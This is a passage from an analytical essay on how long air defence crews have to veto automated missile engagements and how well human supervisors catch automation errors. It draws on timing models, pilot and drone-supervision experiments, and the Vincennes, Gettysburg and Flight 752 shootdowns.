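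If the radar detects the missile at 50 km, the result is minus 8 seconds. The interceptor would have had to launch before the system finished classifying the target, so there is no window and the defence fails. At these speeds, the window disappears once the detection range falls below 62 km. Each extra kilometre of detection range adds two-thirds of a second, while each extra kilometre of keep-out range removes one and two-thirds seconds, because the missile gets there sooner and the interceptor has further to fly.

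The formula gives the longest window the threat allows, but a crew may get less time. Herrera and Foltynova put the time to prepare a Patriot missile for firing at under 9 seconds. If preparation cannot begin until the operator has finished her review, the 25 seconds could shrink to 16. The system may also fire before the last possible moment. Patriot's longest override delay in the 1987 manual, 30 seconds, is longer than the full 25-second window.

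The U.S. Army manual describes shoot-look-shoot, which takes even more time because the crew or the system checks whether the first interceptor hit before firing another. To leave time for this in the example, the battery would have to fire its first interceptor 17 seconds before the radar detected the missile. When time is short, the manual's alternative is to fire two interceptors almost together, so the crew get one chance to object to both.

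A faster interceptor gives the crew more time to veto a launch because it can leave later. Longer range doesn't add time by itself, though it may allow a second shot. CSIS, the Washington think tank, reports that the PAC-3 MSE, a newer version of Patriot's PAC-3 interceptor, has nearly double the range of the original. That figure alone is of little use in estimating how long a crew would have to veto its launch.

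### What a person has to do in that time

To veto a shot, an operator has to notice the planned engagement, identify the track, decide whether to stop the engagement, perhaps consult someone, and act. The veto is usable only if these steps together take less time than *W*.

Hawley and colleagues describe the mental work involved but give no times for the separate steps. They use the engineer Jens Rasmussen's classification of behaviour into three kinds, which helps explain why the times vary so much. Skill-based behaviour is a practised movement that needs no conscious control, such as pressing a familiar switch. Rule-based behaviour follows a stored rule, such as "put a hold on anything inside the safe corridor". Knowledge-based behaviour is reasoning through a situation for which the operator has no rule. It is usually the slowest of the three, and an operator may have to rely on it when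 they suspect that a missile symbol represents a friendly jet with a dead transponder.

The times below are assumptions for illustration, not measurements of air defence crews.

| Step | What the operator does | Ready crew | Surprised crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Sees the alert and finds the track | 1 s | 5 s |
| Understand | Works out what the object is and whose | 5 s | 20 s |
| Decide | Weighs a wrong shot against a missed threat | 2 s | 10 s |
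| Consult | Asks the battalion or another unit | 0 s | 30 s |
| Act | Selects the track and stops the engagement | 2 s | 3 s |
| Total | | 10 s | 68 s |

A 25-second window is long enough for the ready crew to intervene but too short for the surprised crew, even if the surprised crew skips the consultation. Acting is the surprised crew's shortest step, so a better switch would hardly help them. Knowing beforehand which aircraft were due would help them far more.

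The few timings that soldiers and investigators have published are consistent with a time limit this short. *Patriot Missile Soldiers maintain, train to isolate air threats*, an article by Kelly White for the US Air Force, quotes a Patriot tactical control officer who said operators have "as little as 30 seconds" to decide whether to engage. The officer added that higher headquarters is responsible for telling the crew what is a threat. If that information has not arrived when the alert appears, asking for it could take the whole 30 seconds.

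An accident on the American carrier Saratoga in October 1992 gives an idea of how long relayed orders take. During a NATO exercise, an officer gave an order to fire that he meant as part of the drill, and a second operator passed it to the sailor at the firing console. According to Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Missile Firing Mishap*, the sailor began the firing steps at about four minutes past midnight, told the second operator that he was preparing to fire, and waited for an acknowledgement. The first missile left at 41 seconds past the minute. A veto could need fewer steps than an order to fire. But the Saratoga's order passed between a few people on one ship, while a Patriot crew may need an answer from a headquarters many kilometres away.

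A crew who have been watching an empty screen for hours are more likely to resemble the surprised crew. After the 2003 shootdowns, an American general asked Hawley's laboratory how to establish vigilance in a job that was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley interprets the minute of panic as the crew's scramble to understand what is happening so that they can intervene sensibly. If that scramble takes a full minute, it lasts more than twice as long as the window in the example.

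### Many missiles, two reviews

If each review takes 10 seconds, an operator can finish only two in a 25-second window, however many missiles arrive together. A second operator might double that if the two can divide the tracks without losing time.

The result is different if the missiles arrive one after another, because each has its own window. Aviation Week's *Houthi Ballistic Missile Swarms Challenged Saudi Air Defenses* describes a Saudi Patriot battery that shot down six ballistic missiles in 48 seconds. If such missiles came into view every 8 seconds, an operator with a 25-second window and 10-second reviews would fall 2 seconds further behind with each one. She could still review all six in time and would first run out of time on the ninth. If all six appeared at once, she could review only two in time. The number of missiles in a raid is therefore a poor guide to the operator's workload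 unless their spacing is also known. The public part of the article gives neither the spacing nor the engagement mode, so it doesn't show whether anyone could have reviewed the Saudi battery's shots.

### Some threats leave minutes

Short-range ballistic missiles usually fly at up to about 1.5 km per second, and most other threats are much slower. The table applies the formula to several threats, with the same interceptor speed and classification time as before. The speeds of drones, cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons are based on the U.S. Army manual, which gives limits or general descriptions, not exact values. For the aircraft, the table uses the speed of a Navy jet approaching its carrier, about 300 knots according to Liberty Nation's *US Navy Shooting Down Own Fighter Points to Larger Problem*. The detection and keep-out ranges are assumptions.

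| Threat | Speed | Detected at | Must be met at | Veto window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypersonic glide vehicle | 2 km/s (above Mach 5) | 100 km | 20 km | 12 s |
| Short-range ballistic missile | 1.5 km/s | 100 km | 20 km | 25 s |
| Low cruise missile, hidden by a hill | 0.28 km/s (high subsonic) | 15 km | 5 km | 23 s |
| Low cruise missile, flat ground | 0.28 km/s | 40 km | 5 km | 1 min 50 s |
| Faster small drone | 250 knots | 10 km | 2 km | 50 s |
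| Slow small drone | 100 knots | 10 km | 2 km | 2 min 25 s |
| Aircraft | 300 knots | 100 km | 20 km | 8 min |

A cruise missile flies at less than a fifth of the ballistic missile's speed, but it can leave the crew just as little time. The manual says that cruise missiles can fly below 50 metres, where the curve of the earth hides them. A radar on a 10-metre mast would first detect one at roughly 40 km over flat ground, and a ridge could hide it for much longer. Fortune (2024) reported that American sailors under Houthi fire in the Red Sea sometimes had "just seconds" to make decisions. The defenders' best remedy is often to place a radar higher up, for example on an aircraft, because even a more powerful ground radar can't detect a missile behind a hill.

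Drones usually leave more time for each decision, but they are hard to detect. The manual also warns of attacks in which drones, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles arrive from different directions almost at once. An operator who has two minutes for a drone may spend most of that time on the missiles. When a slow drone is the only threat, lack of time is a weak reason for letting a weapon fire at it without anyone's approval.

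The aircraft has by far the longest window and is also the target most likely to have friendly people aboard. But a crew gets those eight minutes only if the software classifies the aircraft correctly and early. If the software labels it an anti-radiation missile when it is already close, as happened with the Tornado in 2003, the crew will think they have only as much time as they would against a missile.

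The length of the veto window is therefore a poor guide to the danger. When the target really is a ballistic missile, 25 seconds is short, but the crew seldom have reason to veto the engagement. They need the time most when something else has been mislabelled as a ballistic missile, and the wrong label may make them think they have less time than they do.

### Stopping an interceptor in flight

If the crew can abort an interceptor after launch, they can still prevent a hit during part of its flight. If an abort command needs *a* seconds to take effect, the crew has (*D* − *R*)/*v* − *c* − *a* seconds in total to intervene. The interceptor's flight time is no longer subtracted, because the crew can now use it. In the example, where the interceptor takes 20 seconds to reach the keep-out range, an abort time of 3 seconds gives the crew 42 seconds instead of 25.

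That calculation assumes that the system waits until the last moment to launch. If it fires as soon as it has classified the track, the interceptor will meet the missile about 35 km out, after a flight of 35 seconds. The crew will have no time to veto the launch but 32 seconds to abort the interception. An automatic system that fires early could therefore leave its crew a useful chance to intervene, though each abort would use up an interceptor.

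The crew can use this extra time only if they can still send the interceptor a command. The U.S. Army manual distinguishes weapons that may need support from a ground radar in flight, such as Patriot, from "fire and forget" weapons such as the shoulder-launched Stinger, which guides itself after launch. The time limit for aborting Patriot's PAC-3 is not public. There is also less time when the interception is closer. At the speed in the example, an interceptor that meets its target 5 km away flies for 5 seconds. If an abort took 3 seconds to work, the crew would have 2 seconds to decide.

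Aborting an interceptor can also be riskier than vetoing its launch. An operator who puts an early hold on a track can lift it if the track turns out to be hostile. But once the last moment for launch has passed, a crew who abort the interceptor cannot send another in time, so a real missile will get through. The crew have more evidence by then, but they also need to be more certain that the track is not hostile.

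Somebody also has to realise that the shot was wrong. On the Saratoga, the officer who had given the order protested that it was only an exercise as soon as he heard that the missiles had gone. According to Naval Safety Command, "it got worse" seventeen seconds after launch: the ship had fired on the Turkish destroyer Muavenet. The officer knew at once that he had not meant to fire, which is more than most crews would know, but he still had only those seconds to get an order back to the console.

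### Time to press and time to find out

An operator can press a switch in a second or two, but she may need much longer to learn something that she didn't know when the alert appeared. Without new information, she can only accept or reject the software's judgement on the same evidence. The Cipher Brief's opinion article argues that a person who independently repeats the machine's work gives up much of the speed that automation was meant to provide, while a person who doesn't may add nothing.

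The dilemma is less severe when the evidence is already on the console. A ballistic missile at 1.5 km per second flies about ten times as fast as a jet at 300 knots, so the crew could catch some mistakes by glancing at the speed. This works only if the radar is measuring a real object, since a false track may come with a false speed. Speed also doesn't show whose jet it is. To identify it, the crew need an IFF reply, a flight plan, a radio call or another unit's report, and most of these come from outside the shelter.

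Waiting can give a crew more evidence, and according to the UK government's inquiry it probably would have done so in the Tornado case. But a crew can wait only as long as would be safe if the threat they fear were real.

Information that arrives before the alert takes up none of the time available to intervene. The Cove, an Australian Army website, points out that the Tornado was flying as one of a pair, that the other aircraft's IFF was working, and that the Tornado was following the published airspace rules. It judges that a crew with the full air picture would have been more likely to identify the track as friendly manually. A working data link would have given the crew that picture without their needing any extra time.

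Connecting a battery to distant sensors could both supply such information and lengthen the window. According to DOT&E, the US Army and the Missile Defense Agency held a simulated engagement in 2019 to test whether Patriot could launch on data from THAAD, a longer-range missile defence system. If another radar raised the detection range in the example from 100 to 150 km, the window would grow from 25 to 59 seconds. The Army's IBCS network is designed to pass on tracks from any sensor, as Defense.info's *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense* explains.

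Having more time does not guarantee that anyone will intervene. On 22 December 2024 the American cruiser Gettysburg fired at two Navy F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea, after its crew mistook the first for a Houthi anti-ship missile. The first jet's two crew members ejected before the interceptor hit, and the second jet escaped by one or two aircraft lengths. Other officers could have stopped the engagement, although the cruiser's captain, not a machine, had decided to fire. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quotes the Navy's investigation, which found that after the first report the battle watch captain did not cancel the engagement or order a cease-fire for almost five minutes.

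The Navy's inquiry attributed the shootdown to several failures, few of which involved a lack of time. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little training together, weak backup within the cruiser and poor cohesion across the group. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the crew did not know their identification friend or foe (IFF) system was failing, and that people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The investigators still concluded that the decision to shoot was wrong given the information available to the captain.

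About a minute passed between the two launches. Somebody called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, but the published accounts do not establish whether the call came before the second missile was launched. If it did, the crew had a clear warning and perhaps tens of seconds to act on it. The ship had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

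## Do supervisors notice when the machine is wrong?

An operator with enough time to stop a wrong shot still has to notice that it is wrong. She may miss the error because her attention has drifted, she has lost track of what the system is doing, or she trusts it too readily. Even if she is watching closely, her screen may show the same bad data that misled the software. Experiments on missile crews are scarce, so most of the evidence comes from airline pilots, air traffic controllers, cadets and people supervising simulated drones.

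### Long watches

Patriot operators on deployment typically work for 12 to 24 hours at a stretch, according to Drzymala and colleagues. Vigilance is psychologists' term for the ability to keep watching for changes over such a period and respond to them. Olson (2001) reviews research on airliners in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* and reports that people are rather poor at vigilance and often miss critical events. In flight simulators, pilots who had handed a task to the automation often failed to monitor it well enough to detect problems.

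People generally perform worst when their workload is very low or very high, and a missile crew can go from one to the other in seconds. Automation can make these extremes worse. In airliners, it removes work during the cruise, when pilots have little to do, and adds work during departure and arrival, when they are busiest. Researchers call this "clumsy automation".

The Army finds vigilance hard to train because soldiers rarely monitor a system for long periods until they deploy. The more experienced soldiers whom Drzymala and colleagues interviewed tended to recognise that crews rely more on the automation as their vigilance falls. This is what the soldiers believe, and the interviewers did not measure anyone's attention.

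### Losing track of what the system is doing

A pilot who flies by hand learns the aircraft's height, speed and heading as part of the job, while a supervisor has to make a separate effort to know them. Human factors researchers use the term "situation awareness" for knowing what is happening and what is likely to happen next.

Olson explains that pilots of highly automated aircraft tend to stop scanning all their instruments and instead check the ones that should confirm what they expect. This works badly when the automation does more than the pilot asked for. In some airliners, for example, entering a new landing runway also deletes the height limits stored for the approach, because the designers assumed that a new runway usually means landing in the opposite direction. If the new runway is parallel to the old one, the pilot still needs those limits but often does not check whether they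 are there.

In 1995 the crew of a Boeing 757 approaching Cali, Colombia, accepted a late change of approach that left them short of time. Controllers cleared them to fly directly to a point called Rozo. The crew entered "R" in the flight computer, which selected a beacon near Bogotá, about 100 miles in the wrong direction. The aircraft turned almost all the way round while descending among mountains. The two pilots took almost a minute to notice, even though they were sitting in it, and the aircraft crashed. In most plausible calculations, the veto window for a ballistic missile is shorter than the time they took.

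Olson also warns that relief crews on long flights supervise the results of instructions that somebody else entered, perhaps wrongly. A missile crew starting a shift similarly inherits the last crew's engagement mode and identification criteria, which may also be wrong.

### Trusting it too readily

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system, sometimes despite contradictory evidence. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) divides the resulting mistakes into errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, and errors of commission, where a person follows the system's wrong advice.

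A veto does not fit neatly into either category. An operator who approves a shot at a friendly jet acts on wrong advice, while one who fails to veto the same shot accepts that advice by doing nothing. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites psychological research showing that people judge harmful inaction less severely than harmful action, even when the outcome is the same. If operators judge themselves in the same way, failing to veto a wrong shot may feel more excusable than approving one, and a veto would make automation bias worse. This inference is plausible, but the experiments below do not test it.

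Accurate software makes the problem harder. Suppose it misidentifies one track in 1,000, and an excellent operator objects to 90% of the misidentified tracks and only 1% of the correctly identified ones. Over 10,000 tracks, she will correctly object to 9 and wrongly object to about 100. More than nine in ten of her objections will be mistakes, and some of those could let a real missile through. She will learn from experience to object less. This may help explain why people made more errors of this kind with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied, a finding Kahn and colleagues cite from a 2016 review.

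The Patriot soldiers who ranked this danger low told Drzymala and colleagues that they would not simply go along with the system when deciding whether to fire, because their training stresses the consequences so heavily. Some also said that no soldier has to identify a track alone. The Army's technical specialists were more worried than the rest, though the groups were too small for a proper comparison. Soldiers' confidence in their own judgement is weak evidence here, because people who trust a machine too much may not know it.

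### Checking the machine against its own data

An alert, sceptical operator can still miss the error. In *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan point out that the false targets caused by neighbouring Patriot batteries appear on the operators' own screens. They say operators have about 15 seconds to reject an automatic engagement, which they consider too short to identify a false target or to confirm by other means whether a real one is friendly.

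A short calculation shows how much this matters. Let *p* be the chance that the software is wrong about a track. Let *s* be the share of its errors that come from data that also mislead the operator, and *m* the chance that she misses one of the other errors. The chance that an error gets past both of them is:

*p* × (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *m*)

Suppose the software is wrong about 1% of tracks and an operator misses 10% of the errors she could detect. If none of the errors come from data she shares with the software, she cuts the error rate from 1% to 0.1%. If 80% of them do, she cuts it only to 0.82%, and perfect attention would bring it no lower than 0.8%. Nobody has published the real value of *s*, the share of errors that come from shared data, for an air defence system. Where it is high, a source of information outside the system would help the operator more than a better attention span.

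Soldiers described other ways an operator and her equipment can go wrong together. A maintenance fault may weaken the system's ability to identify threats without the operator knowing. A poor briefing may leave her unaware that something in the area is affecting the radar.

### Thirty pilots, eight descents

*Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) tested whether people notice errors when automation needs their consent before it acts. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a different conflict, which the pilot could stop by rejecting the automation's proposed action or intervening in it.

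*Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999), an earlier conference paper on what appears to be the same experiment, describes the conflicts. Some were in the goal, where an instruction would break another restriction on the flight or was impossible, such as an order to "descend" to a height above the aircraft. In others, the instruction was reasonable, but the automation did less than the pilot expected, did more, or did the job in an undesirable way. The experiment also varied the time pressure and whether the display used text or graphics.

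The pilots often failed to detect the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so allowed actions they should have stopped. They were particularly bad at detecting faults in how the automation carried out an instruction, and were most likely to miss them when the automation did more than they expected. The tactical director who ordered Patriot launchers to ready in 2003 had much the same problem when the system launched a missile.

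Olson and Sarter blame both poor feedback from the automation and the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do. In one simulator study that Olson cites, nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the page containing the evidence of an error still missed it, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers.

His review also describes a 1999 simulator study, probably this one, in which some pilots had a system that automatically loaded instructions into the flight computer. Those pilots knew less about their aircraft's current state and were less likely to notice when they were told to descend to an altitude above their own. When the aircraft climbed instead, they were slow to correct it or tried the wrong fix, such as looking for a fault in the autopilot.

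Olson (1999) reports in his dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, that pilots with high trust in air traffic control detected fewer conflicts, but that low trust in the automation was also associated with poor detection. A suspicious supervisor may still miss errors because she knows that something could go wrong but not what to look for.

These pilots worked under command by approval, so requiring consent does not by itself make people notice errors. Because the experiment had no veto condition, it cannot show whether approval or veto is worse.

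A survey of 206 airline pilots suggests why people may nevertheless accept a veto when they are busy. The pilots strongly preferred automation that needs their consent, mainly because they wanted to stay in control. But when time pressure or workload was high, or the task mattered less, their preference shifted towards automation that acts unless stopped. Some 78% said that automation had surprised them. Many had also found it too easy or too hard to override, and some had found both. The shift in preference is reasonable if the pilot's main problem is too much work, but riskier if she is also less likely to catch errors when rushed, as the experiment found.

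### Intervening too early or too late

A supervisor who notices something odd must still decide whether to step in. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), Dekker and Woods studied this decision for a proposed system in which aircraft would choose their own routes and air traffic controllers would intervene only when necessary. Human factors researchers call both this arrangement and command by veto "management by exception".

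Four experienced air traffic controllers, an airline pilot and a flight dispatcher gathered around a picture of a future radar display. Two streams of traffic were crossing when one aircraft signalled that its radio had failed. It had just reported starting a climb, and nobody could tell its height or where it would go. The group had to decide what to do under the proposed rules.

One controller wanted to take control of all the incoming aircraft at once, but others objected that this would be "a mad scramble" and would space the traffic more widely than necessary. Asking every pilot to announce each manoeuvre would swamp the controller with messages. Taking control of only the nearest aircraft might push them into the path of those behind. A general warning would help little because nobody knew what the silent aircraft would do. In the end one controller asked, "Since we don't have all the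 parameters, do we have to do anything?"

Dekker and Woods call this a double bind. Early on, the controllers had too little evidence to justify restricting so many aircraft. If they waited for better evidence, they would have to take over a worsening situation with little time left. An automatic alarm would not remove the difficulty, because whoever sets its threshold also risks acting too early or too late. Dekker and Woods mention similar trouble in steel plants in the 1970s, where supervisors of new automated controls were unsure how their actions would interfere with the machine's corrections and often let problems escalate.

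This was one discussion among six people, with a still picture and no time limit. They still could not agree, which suggests that time pressure was not their only difficulty. But the controllers had to redirect many aircraft, whereas a Patriot operator can put a hold on a single track, so a late veto is easier to carry out than a late intervention in air traffic, provided it comes before launch. The early part of the dilemma applies more directly, because an operator who suspects that a missile symbol is really a jet must either stop the engagement on thin evidence or wait for more while the countdown runs.

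### Comparing veto with approval

*Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) compared the two defaults directly. Forty-one people supervised four simulated drones on five-minute missions. Their average age was 24, and most had little or no drone experience. The drones photographed soldiers along several routes, and the participants had to make sure the map labelled each soldier correctly as friendly, enemy or neutral. Each participant tried four arrangements. The software missed two targets on every mission, and in the three arrangements where it also suggested or chose labels, it got two labels wrong.

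| | Manual | Advice | Approval | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correct | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload score | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| People who chose an unsafe route | 4 of 41 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Approval and veto both did better than the other two arrangements, and the small differences between them in accuracy and workload were not statistically significant. But participants left more of the software's wrong labels uncorrected under a veto than under approval. They also found fewer of the targets the software had missed than they did under approval or when labelling everything by hand.

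Participants were poor at catching errors under either default, but this is hard to see from the overall score because the software was right most of the time. If the score covers all 26 targets, somebody who accepted all the software's work would have got 22 right, or about 85%. The average under a veto corresponds to 23 right. So participants corrected a net of about one of the four errors on each mission, and only slightly more under approval.

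The veto in this experiment was also unusually forgiving. The software labelled a target and the participant could change the label afterwards, which is step 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Nothing irreversible happened in the meantime, whereas with a real missile a late correction would be useless. The experiment also excluded six people with extreme scores for trust or distrust, who may have been the most likely to check too little or too much.

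*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) tested four levels of software help for an operator supervising four simulated armed drones as they attacked a list of targets under time pressure. At the highest level, the software acted unless the operator objected. Operators performed best on several measures at this level, but their drones also wrongly destroyed the most friendly targets, a rare error that would be missed by anyone looking only at overall results.

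Giving operators more automated help, short of letting the machine act unless vetoed, did not reliably improve results. Operators did worst with a display that predicted when they would be overloaded and suggested ways to avoid it. They tried to use it to perfect the whole schedule for all four drones, and were overwhelmed.

The attraction of a veto is that one person can supervise more machines. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* draws on work by Ruff and colleagues, among others, to conclude that an operator who must approve the vehicles' actions can control four or five of them, and that only a veto allows a large increase. The experienced operators in its own study could monitor the health of up to 15 drones but manage the missions of no more than three. Cummings and colleagues describe a simulation of Tomahawk cruise missiles in which operators' performance and situation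 awareness were significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12. These numbers show how many vehicles a person can keep running, but an operator who can supervise 15 while everything goes well may still miss the one that is about to attack friendly forces.

### Cadets and an AI adviser

The most recent experiment had more encouraging results. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of the wings and tail. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds for each aircraft. Either an AI or a human analyst then gave them advice that was wrong about half the time, and they could change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 university-educated civilians of similar age from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

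On the easier aircraft, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%, counting trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8% chance of following it and civilians 18%, after adjusting for age, sex, skill and attitudes to AI.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure probably overstates their distrust of AI. It is based on nearly the same number of trials as the total number of easier trials with AI advice, so it seems to include cases where participants already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change.

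The cadets may have done better because of their training, as the researchers suggest, but the experiment does not establish this. They were also better at recognising aircraft before they received any advice, scoring 77% in practice against the civilians' 52%. The cadets switched answers in 8.5% of trials when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told that it was still in testing. That is sensible if the description is true, but the same habit would lead a crew into error if its superiors overstated a weapon's reliability.

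The AI's mistakes were easier to catch than a missile battery's because the cadets made up their own minds before they saw the advice and could check it against a picture of the aircraft. A Patriot operator usually sees the software's label from the start and often has only the radar's data to check it against. The experiment also did not test errors of omission, which resemble a failure to veto more closely than the errors it did test.

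### How well do pilots and students stand in for missile crews?

Psychologists often study automation bias in people who have no stake in the answer. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine tested online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, on tasks they knew nothing about, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker or absent when experts did something close to their real job.

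There is good reason not to apply the drone experiment's error rates to a missile battery. Its participants were mostly beginners with about ten minutes of instruction and a short practice mission, and they faced no penalty for a wrong label. The cadets were closer to the military, but they received only a tiny amount of course credit for taking part. Trained soldiers whose mistakes could kill someone would presumably check more carefully.

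Olson and Sarter's pilots are the best substitutes for missile crews, because they were professionals doing their own job on an aircraft they knew. They still missed many conflicts, so expertise helps less when the system gives poor feedback about what it is doing, which is also a common complaint about Patriot. The pilots had some advantages over a missile crew. They had not been on watch for twelve hours, and they faced a conflict in every descent, while a crew may go through a whole deployment without seeing the software make a dangerous mistake.

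Supervisors sometimes catch errors, and automation can help them. Olson cites studies of instrument landings in which pilots using an autopilot were better at detecting failures, as long as it reduced their workload without hiding what the aircraft was doing. Other research he reviews found that pilots relieved of the details of flying understood their overall route and its hazards better. The same pattern fits the Patriot officers who held fire in 2003 because they had the time and attention to read useful flight data.

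## Would requiring approval do better?

Pilots in Olson and Sarter's study missed many conflicts even though the automation needed their consent before it acted, so command by approval does not prevent inattention. It does change what happens when an operator fails to answer. Whether that helps depends on how many of the proposed targets are friendly, how much harm each kind of mistake does, and whether operators tend to fail by staying silent or giving the wrong order.

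### A model of the two defaults

Suppose the software has proposed a track as a target. Let *p* be the chance that the track is friendly, *F* the harm from shooting down a friend, *M* the harm from letting a real threat through, and *q* the chance that the operator gives the correct answer in time. Assume for now that otherwise she gives no answer and the default takes effect.

Under a veto, her silence does harm only if the track is friendly, so the expected loss is (1 − *q*)*pF*. Under approval, it does harm only if the track is a real threat, so the expected loss is (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)*M*. The factor (1 − *q*) appears in both and cancels. A veto is better when:

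*pF* < (1 − *p*)*M*

Suppose 2 of 11 tracks are friendly, the same proportion as among American Patriot engagements in Iraq in 2003. Then the veto is better when 2*F* is less than 9*M*, that is, when *M* exceeds about 0.22*F*. If the operator answers correctly in time for 90% of tracks, the expected loss over all 11 is 0.2*F* under a veto and 0.9*M* under approval. If she does so for 99%, both losses fall to a tenth of that, so the default matters less as operators get better.

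Counting only lives gives a rough idea of *M* and *F*. The missiles that hit the frigate Stark in 1987 killed 37 sailors, and the airliner that the cruiser Vincennes shot down a year later had 290 people aboard. With those figures, *M* is about 0.13*F*, and a veto is better only if fewer than about one track in nine is friendly. If the friendly aircraft is a fighter with a crew of two, a veto is better unless more than about 95% of the tracks are friendly. This second result leaves out the cost of the jet and the effect on pilots who must fly past their own side's missiles, but the contrast shows why airliners matter so much to the choice.

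The value of *p* is easy to get wrong because it is the friendly share of the tracks that the software proposes to shoot at, not of everything in the sky. The figure of 2 in 11 covers only shots that Patriot units took. If crews had stopped five more shots at friendly targets, 7 of 16 proposed targets would have been friendly, and the veto would have been better only if *M* exceeded 0.78*F*.

### When *q* does not cancel

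The factor cancels only if operators are equally good at stopping shots at friends under a veto and at authorising shots at real threats under approval. To separate the two, let *f* be the chance that an operator stops a shot at a friend under a veto, and *t* the chance that she authorises a shot at a real threat under approval. The veto is then better when:

(1 − *f*)*pF* < (1 − *t*)(1 − *p*)*M*

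The table keeps 2 of 11 tracks friendly and varies *f* and *t*. The percentages are illustrations, not measurements.

| Situation | *f* | *t* | Veto is better if *M* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good at both | 90% | 90% | 0.22*F* |
| Checks less carefully under a veto | 80% | 90% | 0.44*F* |
| Friendly aircraft looks like a missile on the screen | 30% | 95% | 3.1*F* |
| Twenty missiles at once, time to approve six | 60% | 30% | 0.13*F* |

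In the drone experiment by Rebensky and colleagues, participants left more of the software's wrong labels uncorrected under a veto than under approval, so the second row is plausible. The last row describes a saturation attack, in which the operator runs out of time to approve shots.

The third row matters most for air defence. The software proposes a friendly aircraft as a target only after mistaking it for something else, so the aircraft will often look hostile to the operator too. Since real missiles usually look like missiles, the operator will tend to be much better at authorising correct shots than at stopping wrong ones. This multiplies the threshold for preferring a veto by fourteen.

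### Operators who approve the wrong shot

So far the model has assumed that no friendly aircraft is ever lost under approval. That would be true if operators failed only by staying silent, but an operator who believes that a friendly jet is a missile may authorise the shot. Let *a* be the chance that she does. Approval then also loses *apF*, and the veto is better when:

(1 − *f* − *a*)*pF* < (1 − *t*)(1 − *p*)*M*

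Take the misleading screen again. Under a veto, the operator fails to stop 70% of the shots at friends. If she would authorise 60% of all shots at friends under approval, then approval saves only one in seven of the friends that a veto would lose, and the threshold drops from 3.1*F* back to 0.44*F*. If she would authorise 70%, approval saves no friends and merely lets some real threats through. (An operator may also wrongly veto a shot at a real threat. Including that error would count against the veto.)

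Requiring approval therefore protects friendly aircraft from an operator who is distracted, undecided or out of contact, but much less from one who is confidently wrong. Nobody has published a value of *a* for missile crews, though there are well-documented cases of people ordering fire on the wrong aircraft.

### Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

The captain of the Vincennes, Will Rogers, ordered his crew to fire at Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) includes a review by the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Admiral William Crowe. Crowe writes that Rogers had less than five minutes to decide, while his ship was fighting Iranian gunboats. The airliner had taken off from an airfield that Iranian F-14 fighters also used, was heading for the ship, and did not answer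 radio warnings.

The ship's Aegis system had collected accurate data, but the crew misread it. One man detected an IFF code that Iranian F-14s used and announced that the aircraft was an F-14. The airliner was not sending that code. He may have picked up a reply from another plane, because he had left his equipment querying the area around the airfield instead of tracking the aircraft. One officer suggested that the track might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the operations room questioned the identification. About 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire, another crew member began reporting that the aircraft was descending. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, the airliner was flying slowly and climbing in a civilian air corridor.

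Crowe doubted that correcting these errors would have changed the outcome. Without the F-14 label, the track would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and in his view Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. He thought Rogers was right to suspect the aircraft "until proved otherwise", and said the proof never came.

If Crowe is right, the Vincennes had command by approval in form only. The crew could not fire missiles without an order, but the captain needed evidence to hold fire, much as an operator does under a veto. Rules of engagement that treat an unidentified aircraft as hostile by default can remove much of the protection that approval is supposed to give.

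Crowe was defending a captain in his own service, and his argument about the altitude is not very convincing. He concedes that whether an aircraft is climbing or descending can be a "significant indicator". A correct report that it was climbing would have given Rogers a reason to wait, if only for a few more seconds.

### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, 2020

An Iranian air defence unit near Tehran shot down Flight 752 on 8 January 2020, about five minutes after take-off, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran's explanation, summarised in AIN's *Iran Says Air Defense System Failings Caused PS752 Shootdown* (2020), is that the unit had recently moved and its crew did not correct for the move, which left a 107-degree error in the direction of its targets. An airliner leaving Tehran therefore looked like a threat flying towards it.

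The operator was under a standing order not to fire without permission from a coordination centre. According to the defence publisher Janes (2020), recorded information indicated that the operator's message about the target never reached the centre. The operator received no response, judged the aircraft to be a threat and fired without permission.

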